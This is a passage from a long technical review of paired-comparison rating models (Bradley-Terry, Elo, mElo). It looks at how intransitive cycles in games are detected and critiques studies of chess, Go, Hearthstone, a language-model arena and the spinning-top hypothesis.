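Hamilton and colleagues then estimated I from simulated games. In the rock-and-scissors cases, the estimates settled fairly quickly. Matching the true value closely took more than 1,000 games per pair, but a rough indication took far fewer. The cyclic cases took longer. The researchers say this is because results from different pairings carry similar information in a transitive game, while each pairing in a cyclic game has to be learned separately.

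Another reason comes from the formula. Three players in a pure cycle have no transitive component, but luck always gives them one in the estimates, and its size cannot be negative, which lowers I. With 1,000 games per pair, the third case in the table would average about 2.0 instead of 2.25. In the fifth case, the favourite wins 99% of the time, so 100 games between two players have a 37% chance of containing no upset, which would make the estimated log-odds infinite.

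In larger groups, luck raises I instead, because there are more ways for results to form loops than to form a ranking. Ten equal players with 100 games per pair would have an estimated I of about 1.5, although the true value is 1. An estimate above 1 is therefore weak evidence of a cycle unless it is also well above the estimates from simulated players without cycles.

### When skill changes between games

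All of these tests assume that the win probability in each pairing is fixed. Suppose instead that B's true strength stays at 1500 Elo points and C's at 1400, but A's drops from 1600 in the first year to 1300 in the second. A plays B only in the first year and C only in the second. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time.

On any given date, a single ranking correctly orders all three players. But the combined record looks like a cycle, and with 100 games per pair, R is 5.9, about six times the 5% threshold. The simulated tournaments make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't account for changing skill, because the simulated players never improve or decline. More games on the same schedule would make the false cycle look more certain. Singh and Davidov (2024) also distinguish cyclic structure from the poor fit that a fixed model can have when ratings change over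 time.

One remedy is to divide the record into time windows and fit separate ratings in each. This removes the false cycle here, because neither year contains all three pairings needed for a loop, but it would also remove a real cycle with the same schedule. Windows work best when every pair meets in each of them. The analyst can then add up R across the windows and compare the total with simulations that use the same windows. Short windows often leave pairs without games, which breaks the loops, while long windows give players' skill time to change.

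Ratings that follow form have a similar drawback. Cattelan lists several Bradley-Terry models for sport in which strengths change over time, as well as the tennis model that gives old matches less weight. If the first-year games between A and B lose weight, the fitted ranking approaches B, C, A. That ranking is correct if A has declined, but if the three players are in a real cycle, it is wrong about A and B and depends almost entirely on which pair met longest ago.

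Elo can hide a cycle in the same way. Suppose the three players in the running example meet in long blocks, first A against B, then B against C, then C against A. With K = 32, the ratings adjust most of the way to each new pairing within about 30 games. After that, the forecasts stay close to the true 70%, with the usual noise, and the log loss is well below the 0.693 that fixed ratings would give. The ratings rise and fall as if the players' form were changing, even though it is constant.

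In the example with the declining player, a rematch between A and B in the second year would separate the two explanations. If A has declined, B should win 76% of the games, but if the cycle is real, B should win only 36%. Twenty games would usually be enough to tell.

Professional sports teams cannot hold such rematches on request, so researchers have to look for loops that persist. Singh and Davidov tested whether winning margins were additive in nine National Basketball Association seasons between 2015 and 2025. They rejected additivity in every season, with a p-value of 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in the others. Their model assumes a fixed expected margin for each pair of teams and ignores injuries, trades and home advantage, any of which could contribute to the misfit.

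To find the teams responsible, they then removed teams until no loops remained, and named 12 of the 30 teams in 2023–24. That list is much weaker evidence than the test, because teams meet only two to four times a season and a 2–2 split could count in either direction of a loop. Thirty equal teams would form about 1,000 loops by chance.

The named teams also changed a good deal from year to year. A team on the list one season had a 51% chance of being on it the next, compared with 39% for a team that was not. When Singh and Davidov used one season's list to look for misfit in the following season, the test rejected additivity in fewer than a third of resampled data sets for six of the eight pairs of seasons. If particular matchups caused the loops, their effects seldom lasted long enough to help predict the next season.

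## Records of real games: does Bradley-Terry fit, and do richer ratings forecast better?

Basketball teams change every season and meet only a few times, so their results are weak evidence about any one matchup. Chess programs and online game sites have far larger records, which researchers have used to check whether Bradley-Terry fits real results and whether ratings that can represent cycles forecast the next game better.

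### Chess programs and the shape of the curve

Oliveira, Ailon and Davidov (2018), in *A New and Flexible Approach to the Analysis of Paired Comparison Data*, studied a public record of 186 free chess programs. Each program had played about 32 games against each of 40 opponents, and the researchers ignored draws. They kept one rating per program but replaced the logistic curve with one learned from the data, writing the rating gap as a polynomial in the win probability. They fitted the ratings and the polynomial together so that the gaps matched the observed win rates as closely as possible. The learned curve stabilized once the polynomial had degree 7 and the record included at least 60 programs.

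No logistic curve fitted well. The difference is clearest along a chain of three programs, where the first beats the second as often as the second beats the third:

| Each neighbour's chance | First against third, Bradley-Terry | First against third, learned curve |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 59% |
| 70% | 84% | 77% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

The two curves agree for small advantages. For large ones, Bradley-Terry overestimates the stronger program's chance of winning, and the record supports the learned curve, since very few programs came close to winning every game against any opponent. Like Yamasaki's learned curve, this one comes from a model with one number per player, so it is evidence against the logistic curve but not for or against cycles. Matchup effects could partly explain the flatter curve. If some programs win 90% of their games against particular opponents because of a clash of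 styles, those advantages will not add up along a chain of opponents, and a model without matchup effects can only account for this by flattening the curve. Luck may also contribute, since an observed win rate of 90% over 32 games has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

### Eight records, from tennis to language models

Tang and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry on a wider range of games. Most of their records come from people playing online or in tournaments. Renju is a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. In the record for Hearthstone, an online card game, the "players" are 27 types of deck, each used by many people. In the language-model arena, each game is one person's vote for the better of two models' answers.

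| Record | Players | Games | Games per player | Games per possible pair | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 5,013 | 124,948 | 50 | 0.01 | 150 |
| Chess | 184,920 | 11.6 million | 125 | 0.0007 | 2,020 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 190,230 | 53 | 0.007 | 37 |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 1.5 million | 201 | 0.01 | 142 |
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 427,042 | 39 | 0.002 | 776 |
| Go | 426,105 | 12.9 million | 60 | 0.0001 | 193,411 |
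| Language-model arena | 129 | 1.5 million | 23,157 | 181 | 73 |
| Hearthstone | 27 | 62,453 | 4,626 | 178 | 49 |

The last column comes from a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better a model fits after the analyst adds extra terms. Tang and colleagues split each record at random into two halves and fitted Bradley-Terry to the first half. On the second half they fitted it again in two versions, one plain and one with two added terms. Usually those terms were the two players' own ratings from the first half, so the log-odds of i beating j became

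r_i − r_j + α₁ s_i + α₂ s_j

where r is a rating fitted to the second half and s is a rating from the first. If Bradley-Terry is true, the ratings r already contain everything relevant, and the best values of α₁ and α₂ differ from zero only by luck. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from the added terms. After a correction for the large number of ratings, it should exceed about 7.5 only 5% of the time. It was far above that in all eight records, so Tang and colleagues rejected Bradley-Terry in every one.

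With millions of games, though, even a tiny misfit is enough to reject Bradley-Terry. Dividing each statistic by the number of games in the record gives the gain in log loss per tested game. That gain is 0.0002 in chess and tennis, 0.0008 in Hearthstone, 0.00005 in the arena and 0.015 in Go. Only the gain in Go is big enough to matter much for forecasts.

### What the added terms can detect

Adding the players' own ratings seems to test whether the forecasts have the wrong scale or shape. It could not detect a cycle, because every term still depends on only one number per player.

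On closer inspection, the test may not detect a wrong shape either. The two added terms can be rewritten as

a(s_i − s_j) + b(s_i + s_j)

where a is half the difference between α₁ and α₂, and b is half their sum. The part with a is a difference between two ratings, which the fitted ratings r can already supply, so it adds nothing. The part with b gives a bonus to whichever player the record lists first. But Tang and colleagues swapped the listing order at random, to remove the advantage of moving first, so being listed first has no connection with winning. The best long-run value of b is therefore zero. If the ratings r fit the second half as well as they possibly can, the added terms can only gain by luck, whether the game is additive, has the wrong curve or is full of cycles.

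Tang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The test did not reject Bradley-Terry in the dense records, where every player has thousands of games. It also did not reject Bradley-Terry for Blotto, a game about dividing soldiers among battlefields that is known for its cycles.

The rejections in the six sparse records probably have another cause. A player who won every game in the second half has no finite best-fitting rating, so the fitting procedure stops short of the optimum. The first-half ratings add information about such players, so they would improve the incomplete fit even if Bradley-Terry were exactly right.

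For the two dense records, Hearthstone and the arena, Tang and colleagues replaced the added terms with u_i v_j and u_j v_i, where u and v are two numbers given to each player by a single disc fitted to the first half. Ratings cannot reproduce the difference between these two products, so this version can detect a departure from additivity, including a cycle. It rejected Bradley-Terry in both records. As with any disc, the cause could be a cycle or a transitive game in which some players are more consistent than others.

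A third version used each player's Elo rating just before the game. Tang and colleagues introduced it because online sites choose opponents by past results, which could leak information between the two halves. Because Elo ratings change over time and the fitted ratings are fixed, this version can also pick up players' improvement or decline. With an update size equivalent to a K of about 1.7 points, it rejected Bradley-Terry in six of the eight records, but not in Renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12). With a K of about 14, it rejected Bradley-Terry in all eight.

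The Hearthstone result from this third version is not credible. Its statistic of 69,434 corresponds to a gain of more than 0.5 in log loss per game, but the best forecaster in the study beat Elo by only 0.005. The games come from a table of deck matchups, so their order in the record may have revealed the results.

Other evidence suggests that skill or matchmaking changed over time. Tang and colleagues shuffled the order of the chess games 100 times and computed Elo ratings for each shuffle. The ratings from the real order were an outlier among them (p = 0.01), which would be unlikely if the same fixed process had produced every game.

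A test that compares each pair's results directly with the forecast avoids the problem with the added terms. Singh and Davidov's test of winning margins does this, so its rejections in nine basketball seasons are better evidence of misfit. Singh and Davidov also compared their lists of teams involved in loops across seasons, using an index that is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no team in common. The index averages 0.31 over all 36 pairs of seasons, but two random lists of the same size (about 13 of the 30 teams) would average about 0.28. This adds to the doubts about which teams cause the misfit.

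### Forecasting the next game

Tang and colleagues then used five methods to forecast each game from the games before it. Three of the methods, Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, give each player one rating. Glicko and TrueSkill also track how uncertain each rating is, so a newcomer's rating moves faster than a veteran's. TrueSkill uses the bell curve instead of the logistic curve.

The other two methods can represent cycles. Tang and colleagues' version of mElo gives each player eight numbers and no separate rating, which is equivalent to adding four discs together. The pair-by-pair method uses the win rate between the two players so far, after adding ten imaginary games, five won by each side, so that a few results don't produce an extreme forecast. If i has won all three games against j, the forecast is 8/13, or 62%. If they have never met, it is 50%.

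The table gives Elo's average log loss and each other method's difference from it, in thousandths. A negative difference means the method forecast better than Elo.

| Record | Elo's log loss | Glicko | TrueSkill | mElo | Pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 0.6039 | +6.1 | −4.4 | +7.0 | +64.9 |
| Chess | 0.6391 | −4.2 | −8.3 | −0.4 | – |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | −1.0 | −3.3 | +12.3 | +57.8 |
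| Scrabble | 0.6730 | +3.6 | +2.6 | +5.7 | +16.4 |
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | −2.4 | +11.5 | +11.9 | +104.0 |
| Go | 0.6443 | −6.8 | −12.2 | −7.1 | – |
| Language-model arena | 0.6607 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −5.1 | −4.5 |

In seven of the eight records, the best forecaster was a method with one rating per player. In StarCraft, Elo scored 0.571 and mElo 0.583 (lower is better), while the pair-by-pair method scored 0.675, barely better than a coin flip. The pair-by-pair method did badly in every sparse record because most games were between players who had never played each other. Tang and colleagues give no pair-by-pair score for chess or Go, which have 17 billion and 91 billion possible pairs.

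mElo forecast only slightly better than plain Elo in chess, by 0.0004, and clearly better in Go, by 0.007. But TrueSkill beat both methods in both games, although it cannot represent a cycle. The likely reason is how the methods treat newcomers. Plain Elo starts every newcomer at the average and makes confident forecasts from there, while TrueSkill accounts for uncertainty about the newcomer's strength. mElo may get some of the same benefit by accident, because a newcomer's eight numbers start close to zero, which keeps the first forecasts near 50%. So mElo's better score in Go is poor evidence of cycles among Go players.

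mElo's worse scores elsewhere are equally poor evidence that cycles are absent. If matchup effects made typical Elo forecasts wrong by 5 percentage points, modelling them would improve log loss by only about 0.005. In StarCraft, mElo's log loss was 0.012 worse than Elo's, so the error from estimating its extra parameters would have hidden a gain of 0.005. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2026), in *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System*, suspect that mElo's poor results in published comparisons are largely due to incorrect implementation.

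Tang and colleagues chose each method's settings using its loss on the same record they scored it on, so all the scores are slightly optimistic. This should not change the ranking of the methods much, except where the gaps between them are as small as in the arena.

### Cycles among Hearthstone decks

Hearthstone is the only record in which both methods that can represent cycles beat all three single ratings. The gap between Elo (0.690) and mElo (0.685) is small because even the best forecasts of these games are close to 50%. Elo improved on a constant 50% forecast by 0.0033 and mElo by 0.0084, so Elo captured only about 40% of mElo's gain, and the rest depended on the particular matchup.

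These gains correspond to typical advantages of about 4 percentage points from a deck's overall strength and 5 points from the matchup. True cycles are likely when the matchup matters more than overall strength. As a rough guide, suppose that both kinds of advantage follow a bell curve and that matchup effects are independent. Then about 15% of groups of three decks would form a true cycle, or about 450 of the 2,925 groups possible with 27 decks. The share would be 25% if overall strength made no difference.

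Cycles are also plausible in card games. A fast deck may beat one that needs time to assemble a powerful combination, the combination deck may beat a defensive deck, and the defensive deck may beat the fast one by surviving its early attacks. Many people play each type of deck, so differences in their skill largely average out and the matchup accounts for more of the remaining variation in results.

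Still, the forecasts do not identify any particular cycle, and Tang and colleagues did not search for one. mElo could also forecast better in a transitive game if some decks were very consistent. The record averages about 178 games per pair, which is enough to establish a loop in which each favourite wins 70% of the time. A loop at 60% would need about 290 games per pair.

The arena has almost exactly as many games per pair as Hearthstone, yet mElo did no better there than Elo. To beat Elo, mElo therefore needs a game with matchup effects as well as plenty of games per pair. Tang and colleagues found that even when both models were fitted to the whole arena record, the best mElo fit was hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit.

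### Few games per player

Tang and colleagues explain the forecasting results by splitting a method's loss into two parts:

total loss = misfit + regret

Misfit is the loss of the model's best fixed version, chosen using the whole record. Regret is the extra loss from estimating the model's parameters as the games come in. Ratings that can represent more kinds of game have less misfit but more regret, because they have more parameters to estimate. With few games per player, the extra regret is larger than the reduction in misfit, so Elo forecasts better even though Bradley-Terry is wrong. The richer ratings forecast better once each player has enough games for the reduction in misfit to exceed the extra regret.

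Elo also has a theoretical guarantee. Its loss is a convex function of the ratings, so small downhill steps, such as Elo updates, cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If the step size shrinks at the right rate, the average regret per game is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of games. This holds however the results arise, even if players change or form cycles. No such guarantee exists for mElo, which multiplies one player's numbers by another's, so its loss is not convex.

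The theorem's bound is too loose to explain the actual scores. With ratings limited to the range Tang and colleagues observed, the bound is about 21√(N/T) for N players and T games. For Renju that is 4.2 per game, six times the loss from always forecasting 50%. Reducing the bound to 0.005, the size of the Hearthstone gap, would take about 18 million games per player. The evidence that sparse data favours Elo comes from experiments.

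For these, Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 games between randomly chosen opponents, first with 1,000 players and then with 100. Each player had about 200 games in the larger field and 2,000 in the smaller one. The average pair met once in every five cases with 1,000 players and 20 times with 100 players. They used six kinds of win-probability matrix:

| | Strongly transitive | Weakly transitive |
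|---|---|---|
| Advantage depends on the better player | larger for stronger players | smaller for stronger players |
| Advantage depends on the gap in rank | larger for wider gaps | smaller for wider gaps |
| Set separately for each pair | always 60% | random, from 50% to 100% |

With 1,000 players, Elo and similar ratings did well, while methods with more parameters had large regret. With 100 players, mElo or the pair-by-pair method could overtake Elo after enough games if their misfit was lower. All of these games are transitive, so the richer methods overtook Elo by learning non-additive advantages rather than cycles. mElo could beat Elo on a real record in the same way.

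In another set of simulations, win probabilities drifted steadily from one matrix to another, and players met only opponents within 100 places in the current Elo ranking. Elo's forecasts remained reasonable, but mElo's became much worse. Most records of human games have both features, so these conditions are probably closer to online play than random pairings are.

Tang and colleagues also made real records denser by keeping only the most active players. mElo forecast better than Elo on 516,343 games among 480 Go players who had each played at least 5,000 games. The average pair in this group met only four or five times. mElo can still be fitted to such a record because each game helps to place a player relative to the whole field, while the pair-by-pair method uses each game to estimate only one matchup.

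mElo also won on a record that combined eight chess variants, including Atomic and Crazyhouse, restricted to 2,862 players with at least 10,000 games each. Some of the players may be much better at one variant than at another. Their results against each other would then depend on which variants each pair tends to play. Such specialisation would produce matchup effects even if each variant were perfectly additive, so mElo's advantage there says little about cycles in any one game.

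In the cleanest comparison, Tang and colleagues generated sparse and dense records from the same Blotto and AlphaStar win probabilities, with ten times as many games in the dense version. The relative performance of the methods still depended mainly on the number of games. Their rule of thumb is that regret stops limiting mElo once a record has about 1,000 times as many games as players, or 2,000 games per player, since each game involves two players. The six sparse records have between 39 and 201 games per player.

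### When Elo's ranking follows average win rate

In the simulations, Tang and colleagues also counted the pairs for which each method picked the wrong favourite. Methods with a lower log loss generally made fewer such mistakes, so in sparse records Elo was usually a good guide to the favourite as well.

Elo's order also follows average win rate under more schedules than the equal one, in which every pair is equally likely to meet. Players can differ greatly in how much they play, as long as opponents come together at random. Mathematically, the chance of a game between i and j has to be proportional to q_i q_j, where q_i measures how active player i is. The condition for final ratings then becomes

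Σ_j q_j P_ij = Σ_j q_j σ(r_i − r_j)

The left side is i's average win rate, weighted by how active each opponent is. The right side is an increasing function of i's rating, and the function is the same for every player, so a higher rating always means a higher average win rate. (The sums include j = i, as if players sometimes played themselves and won half the time.) In a strongly transitive game, the ratings rank the players correctly, as they do under the equal schedule.

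Real matchmaking does not meet this condition. Tang and colleagues measured the correlation between the two players' ratings in each game, which would be close to zero if players were paired at random. It was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.46 in StarCraft, 0.40 in chess and 0.19 in tennis. Most chess games were between players within 20 percentile points of each other. Only Hearthstone came close to random pairing, at −0.07, since players cannot choose which deck they face.

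Matchmaking by strength can leave the ranking correct, but no theorem guarantees this. In the earlier four-player example, an uneven schedule produced the wrong ranking for a strongly transitive game, and the error is even larger in a five-player example from Tang and colleagues. Player 1 beats everyone 99% of the time, player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time, and player 4 beats player 5 only 51% of the time. The only games played are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5. Player 3 gets a very high rating by beating player 5 99% of the time, while player 2's rating depends on a 70% win rate against player 4. Elo rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2, which implies that player 2 would beat player 3 in 2% of their games instead of 60%.

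Confidence intervals do not reveal the mistake. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and refitted the ratings to 100 random resamples of the results, using the language-model arena's method for putting intervals around its ratings. Player 2's interval ran from 0.72 to 1.17 Bradley-Terry units above player 5, and player 3's from 4.18 to 4.68. The intervals are far apart even though the order is wrong. Resampling shows how much the ratings would vary if the same pairs played again, but players 2 and 3 never meet in any resample.

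## Counting cycles at each rating level: chess and the spinning-top studies

Log loss over a whole record doesn't show where in the ranking any cycles lie. To find out, several researchers have ordered players by rating or win rate and counted the cycles at each level. They were testing whether popular games have many cycles among middling players and few among the best and the worst.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

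In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that if height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling, real-world games are shaped like spinning tops, narrow at the bottom and top and wide in the middle. At the bottom, almost any sensible change makes a very weak player better against everybody, which leaves little room for cycles. At the top, there are few ways to play almost perfectly. In the middle, many styles can coexist, each with its own weakness.

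In the strict version of the hypothesis, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy beats everything in the layers below it, so any cycle stays within one layer. The layers first grow and then shrink from top to bottom.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that many games contain very long cycles. Suppose two players can exchange n yes-or-no signals through early moves that leave the result open. Programs can use those moves to identify themselves, and the one designated to lose then loses on purpose. This creates a cycle of 2^n programs, or 1,024 for ten signals. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the same method should work in a game with random payoffs, so long cycles alone don't show that a game is interesting. The theorem also doesn't establish the spinning-top shape, for which the evidence is experimental.

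### Nash clustering

To measure the width, the researchers use the Nash equilibrium to decide which strategies belong to the same level. If two people each pick a program to play for them, an equilibrium is a way of picking, possibly at random, that neither person can improve on if only they change their pick. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time.

Nash clustering applies this idea repeatedly. The analyst finds the equilibrium for all the programs and puts the ones the equilibrium uses into the top group, then removes them and repeats the process on the rest until none remain. If there are several equilibria, the analyst takes the one that spreads the picks most evenly. The number of programs in each group measures the cycling at that level.

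In a set of five programs, S beats all the others, W loses to all the others, and A, B and C form the loop of the running example, with each favourite winning 70% of the time. The equilibrium is to pick S every time, so S forms the top group alone. Each of the remaining four loses to another of the four, so no single one is a safe choice. Picking A, B and C a third of the time each is safe, because any of the three wins half its games against that mixture and W does worse. A, B and C therefore form the second group, and W forms the third. The group sizes, 1, 3 and 1, make a very small spinning top.

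This method produces a group of more than one program only if the table contains a cycle or an exactly even pairing, whereas the divergence and the cyclic component can be large even in a transitive game. Without a cycle or an even pairing, one of the remaining programs is the favourite against all the others, so the equilibrium is to always pick it, and the group has one member. However, the table usually holds observed results, which can form a cycle by luck. The group's size also doesn't show how strong a cycle is. Three programs that each beat the next 51% of the time in a cycle form a group of three, just as rock, paper and scissors do.

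### Programs of graded strength

Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games, including Hex, Go, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II. For the board games, they needed programs spread evenly from weak to strong, so they varied how many moves ahead a program searched or how many continuations it sampled before choosing a move. Some programs were designed to lose. For StarCraft II, they used programs saved during the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

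Most of the games had the predicted shape, with the largest Nash groups in the middle, but Kuhn poker and rock-paper-scissors did not. Another reviewer noted that the fitted curve matched a small version of Quoridor very closely but AlphaStar fairly poorly. Small populations of programs that trained against one another kept cycling, but populations above a certain size improved instead.

The first reviewer also asked whether a random table of winners would produce the same bell shape, since most players in it win about half their games. It would not for Nash groups. If a fair coin flip decides every pairing, every group with an odd number of members is equally likely to be the top group, so the top group contains half the players on average. With three players, for example, there are three groups of one and one group of three, each with a probability of 1/4. With 50 players, the group sizes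 average 25, then about 12, then about 6, so the shape is widest at the top and has no narrow tip.

A ranking with some luck or some cycles added differs from a pure ranking. Czarnecki and colleagues showed in an appendix that games with both a transitive and a cyclic part have the spinning-top shape. The reviewer accepted this but still wanted tests on random games to see how unusual the shape is.

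The size of a group also depends on how many programs of that strength the researchers put into the table, and a program that searches two moves ahead may play nothing like a human beginner.

*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) reanalyzes the AlphaStar results, a table of 888 programs, by breaking it into small games in which each of two people chooses between two programs. Most of these games had a dominant choice, but a significant share were cyclic. To compare levels, the researchers gave both people the same program from early, middle or late training as one option and drew the other option at random. The results broadly supported the spinning-top hypothesis, but they come from one training run, so they are better evidence about AlphaStar's programs than about StarCraft II players in general.

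### Human chess players in 1,500 bins

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2022, first released in 2021), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang tested the hypothesis on people. They collected over one billion game records from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS). From Lichess they sampled 120,000 games a month, because the site's records for January 2013 contain only slightly more than that. They analysed each year from 2013 to 2020 separately, using 1.44 million games a year and 11.5 million in all.

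Most pairs of players never meet, so Sanjaya and colleagues treated rating levels as the players. They divided the rating scale into 1,500 narrow bins and built a table of bins against bins:

1. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.
2. For each pair of bins, they averaged the scores of the games in which the first bin had White, and separately the scores of those in which it had Black.
3. If there were no games of one kind, they filled the gap with the score that the Elo formula predicts from the middle of each bin.
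4. The entry in the table is the average of the two figures. If it is positive, the first bin beats the second.

The study measured cycling by the size of the Nash groups and by the number of cyclic triples passing through each bin. Both were largest for ratings between 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side, in every year and on both sites. The largest Nash groups contained between 25 and slightly more than 50 bins.

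The histogram of players' ratings peaks in the same range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that many players stop improving there partly because they face many counter-strategies and have to learn to beat many different styles. The researchers therefore recommend studying a wider variety of openings.

They also simulated training on the table. They started with a population of the weakest bins and, in each round, replaced the oldest member with a bin that beat the current members on average. The process settled whenever the population had at least 50 members, about the size of the largest Nash group. The researchers regard this as further evidence of a spinning top.

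### How luck can produce the same shape

The bins group players by rating, not by style of play. Suppose that chess players really came in rock, paper and scissors types, and that each bin contained a third of each. Any two bins with nearly equal ratings would then be nearly even, and the table would show none of the cycles among individual players. A true cycle would appear only if bins a few points apart had clearly different mixtures of styles. If a year's ratings cover about 2,000 points, each bin is only 1.3 points wide. An ordinary win or loss usually moves a player whose rating has settled by several points, so the same person can appear in several bins on one evening.

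Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, give a theoretical reason to expect few cycles among neighbouring rating bins. They show that when results depend smoothly on the players' characteristics, a group approaches a perfect ranking as its players become more similar. This should apply to neighbouring bins because their average players should be very similar, even though two people with equal ratings may be quite unlike each other.

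However, chance can easily create cycles in such a table. There are 1.44 million games for about 1.1 million pairs of bins, or fewer than 1.3 games per pair on average. Matchmaking concentrates the games on pairs of bins with similar ratings, where the true advantage is tiny. The table below gives the chance that the lower-rated bin comes out ahead when the Elo forecasts are exactly right, ignoring draws.

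| Rating gap | 1 game | 9 games | 99 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49% | 46% | 39% |
| 50 points | 43% | 33% | 8% |
| 100 points | 36% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 200 points | 24% | 4% | below 0.1% |

The Elo forecasts that fill in missing results cannot correct such an error. If the lower-rated side won the only game between two bins, the higher-rated side's entry is the average of −1 and a forecast below 1, which is negative however wide the rating gap. Half-filled entries also include the advantage of moving first, which the researchers meant to cancel by averaging over both colours.

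A single upset can create many loops. Suppose a player beats an opponent in one game whose bin is 100 places higher, about 133 points, and every other result follows the ratings. Each of the 99 bins in between loses to the higher bin and beats the lower one, so each completes a loop. At that gap, the lower-rated player wins nearly a third of decisive games.

When both entries for a pair are empty, the higher-rated bin always wins, so the pair can't produce an upset. Accidental loops should therefore be most common at the ratings where the most games are played. If ratings follow a bell curve around 1500 with a standard deviation of 300 points, and opponents' ratings typically differ by 150, then neighbouring bins at 1500 share about 18 games a year, compared with about 2 at 2100 and fewer than one at 2400. Even with 18 games, a bin rated 50 points lower comes out ahead more than a quarter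 of the time.

A population of chess players with no cycles at all could produce a table with a bulge around the most common ratings. This would explain why the bulge coincides with the peak of the histogram, without any link to players who stop improving. Luck could also plausibly produce a bulge of the measured size. If 50 neighbouring bins were indistinguishable, luck alone would put about 25 of them in the top Nash group among those 50, and an average of 294 cyclic triples would pass through each bin. Only a simulation with the real schedule could show how much of the measured bulge comes from luck, because the true ranking makes cycles between more distant bins less likely.

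Sanjaya and colleagues report that the spinning top disappears when there are too few bins, and they chose 1,500 because it was "sufficiently large to demonstrate the existence of the spinning top geometry." They explain that with wider bins, the Elo formula fills in most of the table, because players seldom meet opponents with very different ratings.

That is probably backwards. With 150 bins there would be only 11,175 pairs, with an average of up to 129 games per pair, so a smaller share of the table should be empty. Near the middle of the scale, neighbouring bins would be 13 points apart and could share well over 1,000 games, enough to order most pairs correctly. If the loops came from luck, they would become rarer as the bins widened, which fits what the researchers saw. Real cycles between very narrow bins would disappear too, but it is hard to see why players rated 1500 and 1501 should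 differ in style.

### Checks on the result

Sanjaya and colleagues repeated the analysis with a scale of strength based on win rates instead of ratings, and again found a spinning top. They consider this stronger evidence, but the second analysis uses the same table, so it contains the same accidental loops. For cyclic triples, arithmetic also forces the ends to be narrow, because every loop through a player contains one opponent the player beats and one who beats the player. With 100 opponents, a player who beats 50 can be in as many as 2,500 loops, while a player who beats 99 can be in at most 99. On a scale of win rates, the count must therefore be small at both ends in any game.

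The agreement between years and sites has a similar weakness. If luck produces the bulge, it will appear wherever most players have middling ratings. Finding the same loop, in the same direction, between the same bins in different years would be evidence of a real cycle. The training simulation doesn't add independent support either, since a small population can follow an accidental loop in the table as easily as a real one.

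The journal article doesn't compare its results with simulated records of the kind described earlier, in which the players have no cycles. If the simulated bulge were as large as the real one, the bulge would be no evidence of cycles. Another check would be to split a year's games at random into two halves. Among nearly equal bins, a loop from the first half would reappear in the same direction about one time in eight by luck, and real loops would reappear more often. The researchers could also have used far more of their data, since a sample 100 times as large would make the random errors in the table ten times smaller.

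Sanjaya and colleagues suggest filling in the missing entries with the Glicko-2 formula instead of the Elo formula, because Lichess computes its ratings with Glicko-2. This would make the forecasts more accurate but would hardly affect the number of cyclic triples, because both formulas make the higher-rated bin the favourite. They also suggest following individual players over time. The article compares the bulge only with the histogram, and its only evidence that players get stuck in this range is three threads on chess forums. Lichess starts new players at 1500, which is a simpler explanation for why many ratings are near that value.

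*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites the result as showing that transitivity fails in human chess. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), applied the rating-bin method to just over 10,000 games between people and also reports a spinning top, with the most cycling in the middle of the scale. With so few games, even 100 bins would leave only about two games per pair of bins, so luck could have an even greater effect than in the chess study.

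Games between individuals who have played one another many times would be better evidence than games between rating bins, because only individuals have a style. Czarnecki and Gidel later worked with Bertrand on the disc rating, which they fitted to frequent opponents on Lichess. The fitted disc was transitive, so it gives no support to the idea that chess players of middling strength beat one another in cycles.

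## Models that add a cyclic term to Elo or Bradley-Terry

Fitting a disc to frequent opponents is one case of a more general method, which compares how well two models forecast unseen games. One model has only ratings. The other adds a matchup effect m for each pair:

log-odds of i beating j = r_i − r_j + m_ij

If the effect is 0.4 for i against j, it is −0.4 for j against i.

If the effects were unrestricted, the model would reproduce each pair's past win rate. Researchers have restricted them by placing players in a plane, grouping similar matchups, or pulling weakly supported effects towards zero.

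A transitive game that is not additive also has matchup effects, so a useful control is a third model that departs from Bradley-Terry but cannot represent a cycle, such as one that learns the curve from ratings to win probability. If the model with matchup effects also beats this control, a cycle becomes more likely. The analyst can then check whether any of that model's favourites form a loop, and how certain each favourite is.

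### Multi-dimensional Elo

mElo keeps the Elo rating and also gives each player a point in a plane, with coordinates x and y. In the simplest version, which Balduzzi and colleagues tested on Go programs, the forecast is

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j)

The added term is a single disc, as in the disc rating. It is the product of the two points' distances from the origin and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j. Player i therefore gains most when j is a quarter turn anticlockwise from i, and gains nothing when j is in the same or opposite direction.

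In the running example, the three ratings are equal and the points form a triangle around the origin:

| Player | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | −0.49 | 0.86 |
| C | −0.49 | −0.86 |

For A against B, the term is 0.99 × 0.86 − 0 × (−0.49), or 0.85, the log-odds of a 70% chance. B against C and C against A give the same figure. Four players spaced a quarter of a turn apart would form a ring in which each is favored over the next and players on opposite sides are evenly matched.

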